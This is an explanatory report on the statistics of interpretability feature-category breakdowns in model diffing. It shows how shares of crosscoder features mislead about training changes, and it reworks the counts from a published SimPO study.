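# Why proportions of interpretable feature categories can mislead about what training changed

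## What a feature-category breakdown is and how it is made

A feature-category breakdown is a table showing what percentage of the features found in a language model belong to each category, such as safety, code or multilingual text. A feature is, roughly, a pattern in the model's internal activity that responds to something a person can recognise, such as Korean text or a request for medical advice. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks work on the inside, make one breakdown for a model before some stage of training and another for the model after it. They then take the differences to show what the training changed.

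The practice is part of model diffing, the study of the mechanistic changes that fine-tuning introduces (Dumas, 2025, *Model Diffing*). The name comes from software, where engineers review the lines that differ between two versions instead of rereading the whole program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. The hope was that a safety review of a new model could focus on what had changed since the last one.

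These comparisons involve four stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example conversations, so the model learns to answer like an assistant. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has preferred one answer, and makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect the changes from fine-tuning to be limited in scope, because it typically takes far less computation than pretraining.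 If they are right, the difference between two related models should be easier to understand than either model as a whole.

### From activations to features

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The numbers are called activations, and the list is called an activation vector. The vector contains the information the model has computed about the token so far, but a person cannot interpret it one entry at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small model with 512 neurons in the layer they examined, each supplying one entry of the vector. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

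The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few patterns are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to recover those directions from a finished model's activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write it as two functions:

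$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector. The encoder, on the left, turns it into a much longer list $f(x)$ with one entry per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of those entries to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each non-zero entry by that feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training brings $\hat{x}$ closer to $x$ while keeping the number of non-zero entries small. A feature fires on a token when its entry in $f(x)$ is above zero. The set of features is the dictionary, and the number of features is its width.

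As a toy example, suppose activation vectors have only two entries, and the dictionary has three directions: $(1, 0)$ for Korean text, $(0, 1)$ for HTTP requests and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for legal contracts. The encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the activation vector, keeps the highest score and sets the others to zero. For the vector $(3, 4)$, the scores are 3, 4 and $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$. Only the contract feature stays active, so $f(x) = (0, 0, 5)$, and the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, which is exact. Both neurons were active, and contracts could not have been identified from either one alone. For the vector $(2, 0.5)$, the scores are 2, 0.5 and 1.6, so only the Korean feature stays active, and the decoder returns $(2, 0)$. The missing 0.5 is reconstruction error, which real dictionaries always have.

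Keeping only the top scores, known as TopK, is one way to enforce sparsity. Early SAEs instead penalized the size of the entries (an L1 penalty), and JumpReLU SAEs zero every entry below a threshold learned for each feature. The researcher also chooses the width, because the model does not contain a single dictionary of a fixed width. Bricken and colleagues decomposed their 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026) went up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released for Google's Gemma 3 models have from about 16,000 to about a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active features per token.

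Many papers call the learned direction a "latent" so that "feature" refers only to the concept the model itself is supposed to represent. In category breakdowns, the two words are interchangeable.

### One dictionary for two models

If researchers train one SAE on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version, they get two dictionaries whose entries do not line up. Feature 300 in one has nothing to do with feature 300 in the other. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, gets round this by learning a single dictionary from both models at once. The same text goes through both models, the encoder combines the two activation vectors into one list of feature entries $f_j$, and the decoder has a separate direction for each model:

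$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{tuned}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + b^{\text{tuned}}$$

So a given feature has one firing pattern for the pair, but its direction can differ between them, and so can the length (the norm) of that direction. The length is what matters for sorting. A feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations needs a direction of substantial length in each. One that helps with only the tuned model has no use for a base direction, and the base length should come out near zero. Minder and colleagues use a score, taken from Lindsey and colleagues, that puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

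$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

They call a feature shared when its score is between 0.4 and 0.6, exclusive to the base model when it is below 0.1, and exclusive to the tuned model when it is above 0.9. A feature with length 1.0 in the tuned model and 0.9 in the base model scores 0.55, so it is shared. If its length in the base model were 0.1 instead, it would score 0.95 and be exclusive to the tuned model. A feature that scores 0.7 gets none of these labels.

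The cut-offs are conventions, and they vary. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues count a feature as exclusive if its relative norm, one model's length divided by the sum of the two, is above 0.95 or below 0.05. Under that rule, the feature with lengths 1.0 and 0.1 has a relative norm of 0.91 and no longer counts as exclusive. Some researchers therefore want more than a cut-off. Minder and colleagues added a test called Latent Scaling, which measures how much a supposedly exclusive feature would help to explain the other model's activations. For a truly exclusive feature, the result should be close to zero. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead built exclusivity into the crosscoder by reserving a block of features for each model and fixing the other model's directions in that block at zero.

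### From features to percentages

A dictionary with a hundred thousand features is too long to read, and even the exclusive features can run to thousands. Hence the categories. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, went through the whole procedure in order to find out what a preference-optimisation method called SimPO had done to a Gemma 2 model, and their steps are typical:

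1. Select the features. The selection can be a whole dictionary, but often it is only the features that look new. Boughorbel and colleagues trained one crosscoder on the pretrained and instruction-tuned models and another on the pretrained and SimPO models, and kept the features exclusive to the tuned model in each pair.
2. For each selected feature, search a large body of text for the documents on which it fires most strongly. Theirs was a mixture of web pages and chat logs.
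3. Give those documents to a language model and ask what they have in common. The prompt asked Claude 3 Opus for a label of one to five words, a description of two or three sentences, and a statement of how confident it was.
4. Sort the descriptions into categories. Boughorbel and colleagues used a second prompt to group them into thirty categories, such as code generation or the filtering of sexual content, and then gathered the thirty into seven broad classes.
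5. Count the features in each category, divide by the total, and set the results for the two models side by side.

The categories can also be chosen in advance instead of derived from the feature descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) used five types (semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction and other) and had GPT-4 assign each feature to one of them. Two graduate students then checked 500 features per layer by hand. With either method, a language model does most of the interpretation. It can mislabel a feature, just as a crosscoder can assign a feature to the wrong model, and both kinds of error affect the counts.

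The last step needs some notation. Let $n_i$ be the count for category $i$, and let $N$ be the total over all categories, $N = n_1 + n_2 + \dots$ The share of category $i$ is then

$$p_i = \frac{n_i}{N}$$

If each feature goes into exactly one category, the shares sum to one. With 12 safety features among 80, $n_i = 12$, $N = 80$ and $p_i = 0.15$, or 15 per cent. Suppose the share after training is 18 per cent. Some authors would report a rise of 3 percentage points, and others a rise of 20 per cent, since 18 is a fifth more than 15. The 20 per cent is the increase in the share, $p_i$, and the number of safety features, $n_i$, may not have risen by the same proportion.

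### Three quantities called "proportion"

Papers use the word "proportion", or a near equivalent such as "normalised frequency", for quantities with quite different totals.

Sometimes $N$ is the size of the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model, a little under half a per cent of the dictionary per model. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) also report a share of all features in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*. They took SAEs trained on a Llama language model and trained them further on the activations of a version that also handles images, which let them compare each feature's direction before and after. About 5 per cent of the features both responded to images and had turned far enough to count as adapted.

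In other papers, $N$ is the length of a selected list. The SimPO percentages are shares of such lists. Boughorbel and colleagues worked with lists of around a hundred exclusive features, each list drawn from a dictionary of 114,688 features. The percentage depends heavily on which total is used. Twenty safety features would be 20 per cent of a list of one hundred but less than 0.02 per cent of that dictionary.

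A share can also measure activity on a body of text, in which case $n_i$ no longer counts features. Naghashyar and colleagues define a feature's firing frequency as the number of tokens on which it fires, divided by the number of tokens in the dataset. A category's share of activity is the total firings of its features divided by the total firings of all features in the dictionary. One can also add up the strengths of the firings instead of counting them. A category with a few features that fire often can then have a larger share than one with many features that rarely fire. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features in their crosscoders fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones. If one feature in a hundred were exclusive and that ratio held, exclusive features would make up 1 per cent of the dictionary and about 9 per cent of the firings.

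Shares of activity depend on the text as well as on the model. Naghashyar and colleagues used this to look for features that fired more often on questions about where things are in an image than on general questions about images. They ran the same model and dictionary on both kinds of question, so only the questions differed. A comparison of activity before and after training therefore has to use the same text for both models, or the difference may come from the text.

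All of these quantities have the form $n_i/N$, and a training comparison gives a $p_i$ for the model before training and another for the model after. Because $N$ includes every other category, $p_i$ can change even when $n_i$ does not. Still, it is natural to read a rise or fall in a category's share as a sign that training strengthened or weakened that category, and Boughorbel and colleagues sort their results into "enhanced" and "diminished" capabilities.

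## Why a rise in one share forces falls in others

Suppose a researcher labels the features found in a model before training and counts 20 safety features, 40 code features and 40 language features. After training, each category has a share of one third. The numbers are invented, and very different changes in the counts fit them equally well:

| | Safety | Code | Language | Total | Safety share |
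|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 20% |
| After, if safety doubled | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 33.3% |
| After, if safety stayed the same | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 33.3% |
| After, if safety halved | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 33.3% |

If the shares of safety, code and language features go from 20, 40 and 40 percent to a third each, the percentages alone don't show what training changed. Training might have doubled the number of safety features and left the others alone. It might have removed half of the code and language features without touching safety. Or it could have removed features of every kind, but proportionally fewer from safety.

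The information disappears when the researcher divides by the total. Statisticians call this operation closure, and Pawlowsky-Glahn, Egozcue and Tolosana-Delgado (2011), in *Lecture Notes on Compositional Data Analysis*, define it for any list of positive amounts. For $D$ categories, with shares that sum to one, it is

$$\mathcal{C}(n_1, \dots, n_D) = \left(\frac{n_1}{N}, \dots, \frac{n_D}{N}\right), \qquad N = n_1 + \dots + n_D$$

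The result is a composition, and each of its entries is a part. Multiplying every amount by the same factor leaves the composition unchanged, because the factor cancels. For example, (40, 40, 40), (20, 20, 20) and (10, 10, 10) all give the same three shares. Geometrically, if you plot the three counts as a point in space, closure moves that point along a straight line towards the origin until its coordinates sum to one. Every point on that line ends up in the same place, so you can't tell from the end point how far the original was from the origin.

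The shares sum to one both before and after training, so their changes must sum to zero. Safety gained 13.3 percentage points, so code and language had to lose 13.3 between them, whatever happened to their counts. In the row where safety doubled, the code and language counts stayed the same, yet both shares fell by 6.7 points. Someone working only from the percentages could report one rise and two falls when only the safety count had changed.

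The size of these forced falls depends on each category's starting share. Suppose there were 20 safety, 70 code and 10 language features at the start, and training again added only 20 safety features. Code would fall from 70 to 58.3 per cent, and language from 10 to 8.3 per cent. Both shares shrink by the same factor, but code loses 11.7 percentage points and language only 1.7. A reader comparing those losses could wrongly conclude that training reduced code most.

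Geologists have run into the same ambiguity with real data. Pawlowsky-Glahn and her co-authors discuss a 2005 paper by Solano-Acosta and Dutta, who compared a sandstone with the younger sand derived from it. The sandstone grains were 53 per cent quartz, 41 per cent feldspar and 6 per cent rock fragments, while the sand grains were 37, 53 and 10 per cent. Geologists expect feldspar and rock fragments to become less common as a sediment matures, so this looked like a trend in the wrong direction. But the percentages alone can't show which amounts changed. For every 100 grams of sandstone, the quartz could have stayed the same while the sand gained 35 grams of feldspar and 8 grams of rock fragments, or the feldspar could have stayed the same while the sand lost 25 grams of quartz and gained 2 grams of rock fragments.

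### The missing total

A little algebra shows exactly what closure removes. With $n_i$, $p_i$ and $N$ as the count, share and total before training, and $n_i'$, $p_i'$ and $N'$ as the same quantities afterwards, $n_i = p_i N$ and $n_i' = p_i' N'$. Dividing the second equation by the first and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{n_i'}{n_i} = \log\frac{p_i'}{p_i} + \log\frac{N'}{N}$$

So the log change in the count is the log change in the share plus the log change in the total. Morton, Marotz and colleagues (2019), in *Establishing microbial composition measurement standards with reference frames*, use this identity for bacteria, where the counts are numbers of cells. With logarithms to base 2, a change of +1 is a doubling and a change of −1 is a halving, and the safety category works out as follows:

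| | Log change in share | Log change in total | Log change in count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety doubled | +0.74 | +0.26 | +1 |
| Safety stayed the same | +0.74 | −0.74 | 0 |
| Safety halved | +0.74 | −1.74 | −1 |

A published table of shares gives only the +0.74. Since the safety share grew by a factor of 1.67, the safety count fell only if the total shrank to less than 60 per cent of its earlier size. The shares can't show whether it did, because they don't determine $N'/N$.

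They do have a bearing on how the categories moved relative to each other. The total term is the same for every category, so it drops out when one category's equation is subtracted from another's:

$$\log\frac{n_i'}{n_i} - \log\frac{n_j'}{n_j} = \log\frac{p_i'}{p_i} - \log\frac{p_j'}{p_j}$$

For safety and code, the right-hand side is 0.74 − (−0.26) = 1. Safety doubled relative to code, and this is true in every row of the table. (Log-ratio methods build on this cancellation.)

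With $D$ categories there are $D$ unknown changes in count. The shares fix only $D - 1$ independent differences between them, so one number remains unknown, and it shifts all $D$ changes up or down together. The shares therefore rank the categories from the one that grew most (or shrank least) to the one that shrank most (or grew least), but they don't show whether any given category grew or shrank, and even the top-ranked category may have lost features.

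Morton and colleagues found a case like this when nine volunteers gave saliva samples before and after brushing their teeth. DNA sequencing measured each kind of bacterium's share, and a cell counter measured the total number of cells, which fell after brushing. The share of *Actinomyces*, a genus that anchors itself to the tooth surface, rose significantly (p = 0.002), but its cell count did not. *Haemophilus*, which lives on the outside of the bacterial film and comes off more easily, fell in both share and count, though the fall in count was barely significant (p = 0.048). Someone who saw only the shares would conclude that brushing makes *Actinomyces* multiply. Across all the bacteria in the study, the p-values from tests on shares had almost no relation to those from tests on counts (rank correlation 0.09).

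A category's share is its count divided by the total, so the direction of the error depends on how the total changed. When the total falls, shares overstate the growth of every category, and a category whose count stayed the same can appear to have grown. When the total rises, shares understate growth and can hide a real increase.

Reporting the relative change in a share makes this harder to spot. "Safety features up 67 per cent" sounds like a count, but the figure comes from the share, and it is really a ratio of two growth factors:

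$$\frac{p_i'}{p_i} = \frac{n_i'/n_i}{N'/N}$$

In the example, the ratio is 1.67 whether safety doubled (2/1.2), stayed the same (1/0.6) or halved (0.5/0.3). The ratio also doesn't show how many features are involved, since a category that goes from 3 to 5 features on a list of one hundred is up 67 per cent too. Percentage points don't show relative change. Pawlowsky-Glahn and her co-authors point out that a part going from 5 to 10 per cent has doubled, while a part going from 50 to 55 per cent has grown by only a tenth, although both gained five points. Printing the two counts and the two totals avoids these problems and takes little space.

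### Correlations between shares

Sometimes there are more than two breakdowns to compare. A researcher might make one for every layer of a model, or for a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments in training. It is then tempting to ask which categories rise and fall together, and to answer by computing the correlation between their shares. Here is an invented example with four checkpoints:

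| Checkpoint | Safety count | Language count | Code count | Safety share | Language share | Code share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 18.8% | 39.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 22 | 38 | 140 | 11.0% | 19.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 18 | 42 | 140 | 9.0% | 21.0% | 70.0% |
| 4 | 22 | 42 | 40 | 21.2% | 40.4% | 38.5% |

The counts are chosen so that every pair of categories has a correlation of exactly zero. But the safety and language shares have a correlation of 0.97, which would normally suggest that the model learns the two together, and the safety and code shares have a correlation of −0.99. Changes in the code count cause both correlations. When the number of code features rises sharply, the total rises too, and the safety and language shares fall together because both are divided by that total.

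Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, warned about common denominators in 1897, in a paper on what he called spurious correlation. George Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* has the argument in a short form. Take measurements of three bones from many skeletons and group them in threes completely at random, so that the lengths in a group have nothing to do with each other. Now divide two of the lengths in each group by the third. The two ratios will have a correlation of about 0.5, because an unusually long third bone makes both of them small and an unusually short one makes both of them large. If $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the coefficients of variation of the three lengths (the standard deviation divided by the mean), the spurious correlation is approximately

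$$\rho = \frac{v_3^2}{\sqrt{(v_1^2 + v_3^2)(v_2^2 + v_3^2)}}$$

When all three coefficients of variation are equal, the correlation between the ratios is exactly one half. An exercise in Yule's textbook uses Pearson's skull data, with coefficients of 3.89 per cent for breadth, 3.50 for height and 3.24 for length. The formula gives a correlation of 0.43 between the breadth/length and height/length ratios, even if the measurements come from skulls combined at random.

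Shares differ from Pearson's ratios in one respect. The denominator is not a separate third measurement, because the total already includes both numerators. This adds a pull in the negative direction, which is easy to derive. The shares sum to one, and a quantity that never varies has zero covariance with anything, so

$$0 = \operatorname{Cov}\Big(p_i,\ \sum_{j} p_j\Big) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \operatorname{Cov}(p_i, p_j)$$

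and therefore

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \operatorname{Cov}(p_i, p_j) = -\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$$

If a share varies, its covariances with the other shares must add up to the negative of its variance, so at least one of them is negative. This holds even if the underlying amounts are unrelated. In the checkpoint table, the safety share has a variance of 26 (in squared percentage points). Its covariances with the language and code shares are 49 and −75, which add up to −26.

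With only two categories, the correlation between the shares is always −1. With $D$ categories whose shares vary equally, the average correlation between pairs of shares is $-1/(D-1)$. This is −0.5 for three categories, −0.17 for the seven classes that Boughorbel and colleagues used, and −0.03 for their thirty finer categories.

The geologist Felix Chayes took up this negative bias in 1960. A chemical analysis of a rock lists its constituents as percentages of the whole, so they have a constant sum, but geologists were correlating them as if they could vary freely. The constant sum produces some negative correlations by itself, so a negative correlation between two constituents may not be evidence that one replaces the other as the rock forms. John Aitchison, the statistician who later developed the log-ratio approach, complains in *Compositional Data Analysis* that most researchers ignored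 the warnings, and that the people giving them studied how the constant sum distorts standard methods when they should have been looking for a better method.

Chayes and the statistician William Kruskal later proposed a test for correlations between proportions, but it was limited by the same missing information. Kork (1977), in *Examination of the Chayes-Kruskal procedure for testing correlations between proportions*, analysed the approximation behind the test and concluded that even identifying which amounts were correlated before conversion to proportions is "essentially impossible". Using more variables or larger samples does not help.

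Correlations between shares also depend on which categories are in the table. Suppose the researcher with the four checkpoints drops code and rescales safety and language to sum to 100 per cent. The safety shares become 32.1, 36.7, 30.0 and 34.4 per cent, with language making up the rest. The correlation between the two goes from 0.97 to −1, although the feature counts are unchanged. Leaving out an "other" or "unclear" category has the same kind of effect. Greenacre (2021) gives a budget example in which the correlation between the health and education shares depends on which other items the table includes.

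The effect can be large in real data too. *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues, 2022) uses a survey of 6,799 soil samples from Northern Ireland, each analysed for 52 chemical elements. The correlation between lanthanum and yttrium is 0.479 when they are expressed as shares of all 52 elements, but −0.344 when they are expressed as shares of only the nine rare earth elements. Two geochemists with the same soil could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether lanthanum and yttrium occur together, depending on which elements they included in the total.

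Researchers disagree about how much this matters when a table has hundreds or thousands of parts. Greenacre and his co-authors argue that the distortion becomes diluted and can be small enough to ignore. Gloor, Macklaim and colleagues (2017), in *Microbiome Datasets Are Compositional*, say that it cannot be diluted away. Both are partly right, because the average negative correlation shrinks as categories are added, but one large, unstable category can change the total no matter how many small ones there are. The dispute mostly matters little for feature breakdowns, since both groups would consider seven or even thirty categories a small number.

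### When "a larger share" becomes "more"

Percentages are not a problem when they are used only as a description. "Safety features made up a fifth of the labelled features before training and a third afterwards" is true in every version of the opening example. Sometimes the share is the quantity one wants. For example, if a reviewer plans to read features picked at random, the safety share is the chance that the next one will be about safety. In some fields, the total has no meaning worth keeping. In the Northern Ireland survey, the total mainly reflects how much material the laboratory processed, so Greenacre and his co-authors lose no useful information by dividing it out.

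The mistake is to read "a larger share" as "more". "Training increased the number of safety features" is false in two of the three versions. "Training strengthened the model's safety features" is even less justified, because it turns a count into a claim about what the features do. Reading a smaller share of code features as "training removed code features" is the same mistake, and the claim is false if the number of safety features doubled and nothing else changed. Phrases like "at the expense of" make it worse by suggesting that one category pushed another out. Gloor and colleagues give the example of ladybugs moving into an area where tigers live. The tigers' share of the animals goes down, but the number of tigers stays the same.

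Converting a share to a count requires separate evidence about the total. Aitchison illustrates this with a planter of water, soil and seed. In the evening the proportions are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and by morning they are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. If the planter held 18, 12 and 6 kilos in the evening, rain could have doubled the water to 36 kilos, or wind could have blown away half of the soil and seed and left the water at 18 kilos. The proportions fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two, equally well. But if he had heard the windows rattling in the night and found the rain gauge empty in the morning, he would have had good reason to think wind was the cause.

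## A published breakdown worked through in whole counts

In their SimPO study, Boughorbel and colleagues reported the share of features in each class and the total number of features in each list, so we can calculate the counts. Some of their conclusions look very different as counts.

The study began with a puzzle about a leaderboard. Gemma-2-9b-it is a chat model that Google made by instruction-tuning Gemma-2-9b-pt, a pretrained model with nine billion parameters. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained the chat model further with a preference-optimisation method of their own. The chat model wrote up to five answers to each prompt $x$, and a separate scoring model supplied a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Training then minimised

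$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to an answer $y$, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The loss falls as the preferred answer's per-token probability rises relative to the rejected answer's, and $\gamma$ sets the target margin between them.

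The new model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare answers, rose from 51.1 to 72.4 per cent. On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where people vote between two models' answers, it climbed from 36th place to 25th. Boughorbel and colleagues suspected that style explained a good part of this improvement. In LMArena's style-corrected ratings, the overall gain shrinks from 20 points to 15, and a 10-point gain in maths becomes a 12-point loss. The team used model diffing to find out whether SimPO had improved the model's capabilities or only the style of its answers.

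### The published result

Their first crosscoder compared the two chat models directly and found no feature exclusive to either. They then compared each chat model with the pretrained model in a separate crosscoder. Both of these crosscoders used activations from layer 20 and 200 million tokens of text. One yielded 113 features exclusive to the instruction-tuned model, and the other yielded 92 exclusive to the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus labelled the features, which went into thirty categories and seven classes.

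In the abstract, Boughorbel and colleagues credit SimPO with gains of 151.7 per cent in instruction following, 43.8 per cent in multilingual capabilities and 32.8 per cent in safety. They also report drops of 68.5 per cent in hallucination management and 44.1 per cent in the model's references to itself. They argue that the rise in instruction following explains why SimPO often gives well-structured answers. Given the fall in hallucination detection, they ask whether SimPO traded some of the model's self-monitoring for a more confident tone.

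All of these figures are relative changes in a share. Safety features made up 16.07 per cent of the first list and 21.35 per cent of the second, a relative increase of 32.8 per cent. The methods section describes the quantity as a "normalized frequency", but the caption of the main table calls the figures "latent count changes (%)", so a hurried reader will take them for changes in the number of latents.

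### Recovering the counts

The counts below were reconstructed for this report from percentages published by Boughorbel and colleagues, who did not print the counts. This works because a percentage given to two decimal places, from a list of about a hundred items, can usually come from only one fraction.

With totals of 112 and 89, every percentage in both columns matches a whole number of features. No other total up to 113 fits the first column, and no other total up to 92 fits the second. The obvious totals, 113 and 92, don't fit because seven features out of 113 would be 6.19 per cent, while the table has 6.25, and eight out of 92 would be 8.70 per cent, while the table has 8.99. The difference listed for information processing also supports totals of 112 and 89. Subtracting the two printed shares gives 1.02 points, but the table has 1.01, which is what 16/89 − 19/112 gives when the shares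 aren't rounded first.

One feature is missing from the first list and three from the second, perhaps because they had no usable label. The classes in the first column also add up to 111, not 112, so the total includes one feature that is in none of the seven classes.

| Class | Instruction-tuned | SimPO | Change in count | Published change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +14.3% | +43.8% |
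| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +5.6% | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | −15.8% | +6.0% |
| Format and structure control | 12 | 10 | −16.7% | +4.9% |
| User interaction management | 16 | 11 | −31.3% | −13.5% |
| Specialised capabilities | 32 | 21 | −34.4% | −17.4% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | −42.9% | −28.1% |
| Unclassified | 1 | 0 | | |
| Total | 112 | 89 | −20.5% | |

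Safety and linguistic capabilities each gained one feature, but their shares rose by 32.8 and 43.8 per cent, mostly because the second list is shorter. If the number of safety features had stayed at 18, their share would still have risen from 16.1 to 20.2 per cent, and the published change would have been +25.8%. Any class whose count did not change would show the same increase, because 112/89 is 1.258. (With 113 and 92 as the totals, the figure would be +22.8%.) A class with a published change of zero would have lost about a fifth of its features.

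Information processing went from 19 features to 16, and format control from 12 to 10. Both lost less than a fifth of their features, so their shares went up and the table shows them as small gains. Of the four classes with a published rise, only two have more features than before, and they have one more each.

### The largest percentages

The most striking numbers are in a second table, where Boughorbel and colleagues list ten of the thirty categories, the five that rose most and the five that fell most. The same totals also fit these percentages.

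| Category | Instruction-tuned | SimPO | Published change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Factual verification | 2 | 3 | +88.8% |
| Sexual content filtering | 5 | 7 | +76.2% |
| Multilingual processing | 4 | 5 | +57.3% |
| Code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
| Query classification | 10 | 5 | −37.1% |
| Structured output generation | 8 | 4 | −37.1% |
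| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

Instruction following went from two features to four, and hallucination detection went from four to one. In this table, a doubling appears as +151.7% and a halving as −37.1%, which makes the gains look much larger than the losses. But in whole counts, the five rising categories gained 8 features in total, while the five falling categories lost 20.

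The counts are so small that if Claude 3 Opus had put one of the four instruction-following features in another category, the headline figure would have been +88.8% instead of +151.7%. That would not take a gross error, because the categories are similar. Boughorbel and colleagues define instruction following partly as detecting "formatting requirements", and template following partly as adapting the output to "specified formats".

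The category counts also explain the class totals. Sexual content filtering gained two features, but the safety class gained only one because the other five safety categories together fell from 13 features to 12. Error handling lost three features, all from hallucination detection. Instruction following doubled, but its class, user interaction management, shrank from 16 features to 11, mainly because query classification lost five of its ten.

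Specialised capabilities had the largest loss, 11 features. Boughorbel and colleagues discuss this loss under the heading "Code Generation & Math", but none of their thirty categories is about maths, and the class also includes creative writing, role-play, business correspondence and the model's descriptions of itself. Code generation accounts for 3 of the 11 lost features, and the model's descriptions of itself account for 5.

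### How much of this could be chance

A chi-square test offers a rough check on whether the two lists differ in their mix of classes. Of the 200 classified features, 37 are about safety and 111 come from the instruction-tuned list. If both lists had the same mix, about 20.5 safety features would be on that list and 16.5 on the other. The actual counts are 18 and 19. The test squares each difference between the actual and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results over all seven classes and both lists. The sum is about 2.2 on 6 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.90. This means that if both lists were random draws from a single mix of features, they would differ at least this much about nine times out of ten.

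The individual headlines do no better. For instruction following, the ratio of the two shares is 2.5. The usual approximation for the standard error of its logarithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{89} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{112}} \approx 0.85$$

This gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.47 to 13, so the data are compatible with anything from a halving of the share to a thirteenfold increase. The interval for safety runs from 0.74 to 2.4, and the one for hallucination detection from about 0.04 to 2.8. All three include 1, the ratio for no change in the share.

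If the six instruction-following features on the two lists were scattered at random over the 201 places, four or more would land on the SimPO list about a quarter of the time. For the five hallucination features, the chance that at most one would land there is also about a quarter. Boughorbel and colleagues selected these categories from thirty because their shares had changed most, so some large ratios would be expected by chance alone.

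These calculations are rough gauges, not proper tests. They treat features as independent draws from a large population, but features are not independent. A dictionary can split one concept into several similar features, which would tend to get the same label and rise or fall together. In that case, the intervals understate the real uncertainty. The meaning of "chance" is also debatable here, because the 113 features are all the exclusive features the crosscoder found, not a sample. It probably best refers to the variation one would see after training the crosscoders again, which nobody can estimate from one run of each.

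The fall in the total has the same weakness. The number of exclusive features depends on the crosscoder as well as on the model. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the same pair of models, the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Using the same cut-off, they found 3,176 features exclusive to the chat model with an L1 penalty and 134 with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that applies the limit across a whole batch of text. Boughorbel and colleagues used BatchTopK for both of their lists, so they avoided a discrepancy that large. But they compared two separately trained dictionaries, so the difference of 21 features may not come from SimPO.

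### The same method with nearly equal totals

In an appendix, Boughorbel and colleagues apply the same procedure to another model that Meng and colleagues trained, a version of Gemma-2-9b-it tuned with an older method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO does not divide by answer length, and it measures each answer's probability relative to the probability the starting model gave it. Boughorbel and colleagues don't give the length of the DPO list, but the smallest total that fits all seven percentages is 109, and the resulting counts add up to exactly 109.

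| Class | Instruction-tuned | DPO | Change in count | Published change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 9 | +28.6% | +32% |
| User interaction management | 16 | 20 | +25.0% | +28% |
| Format and structure control | 12 | 14 | +16.7% | +20% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 16 | −11.1% | −9% |
| Specialised capabilities | 32 | 28 | −12.5% | −10% |
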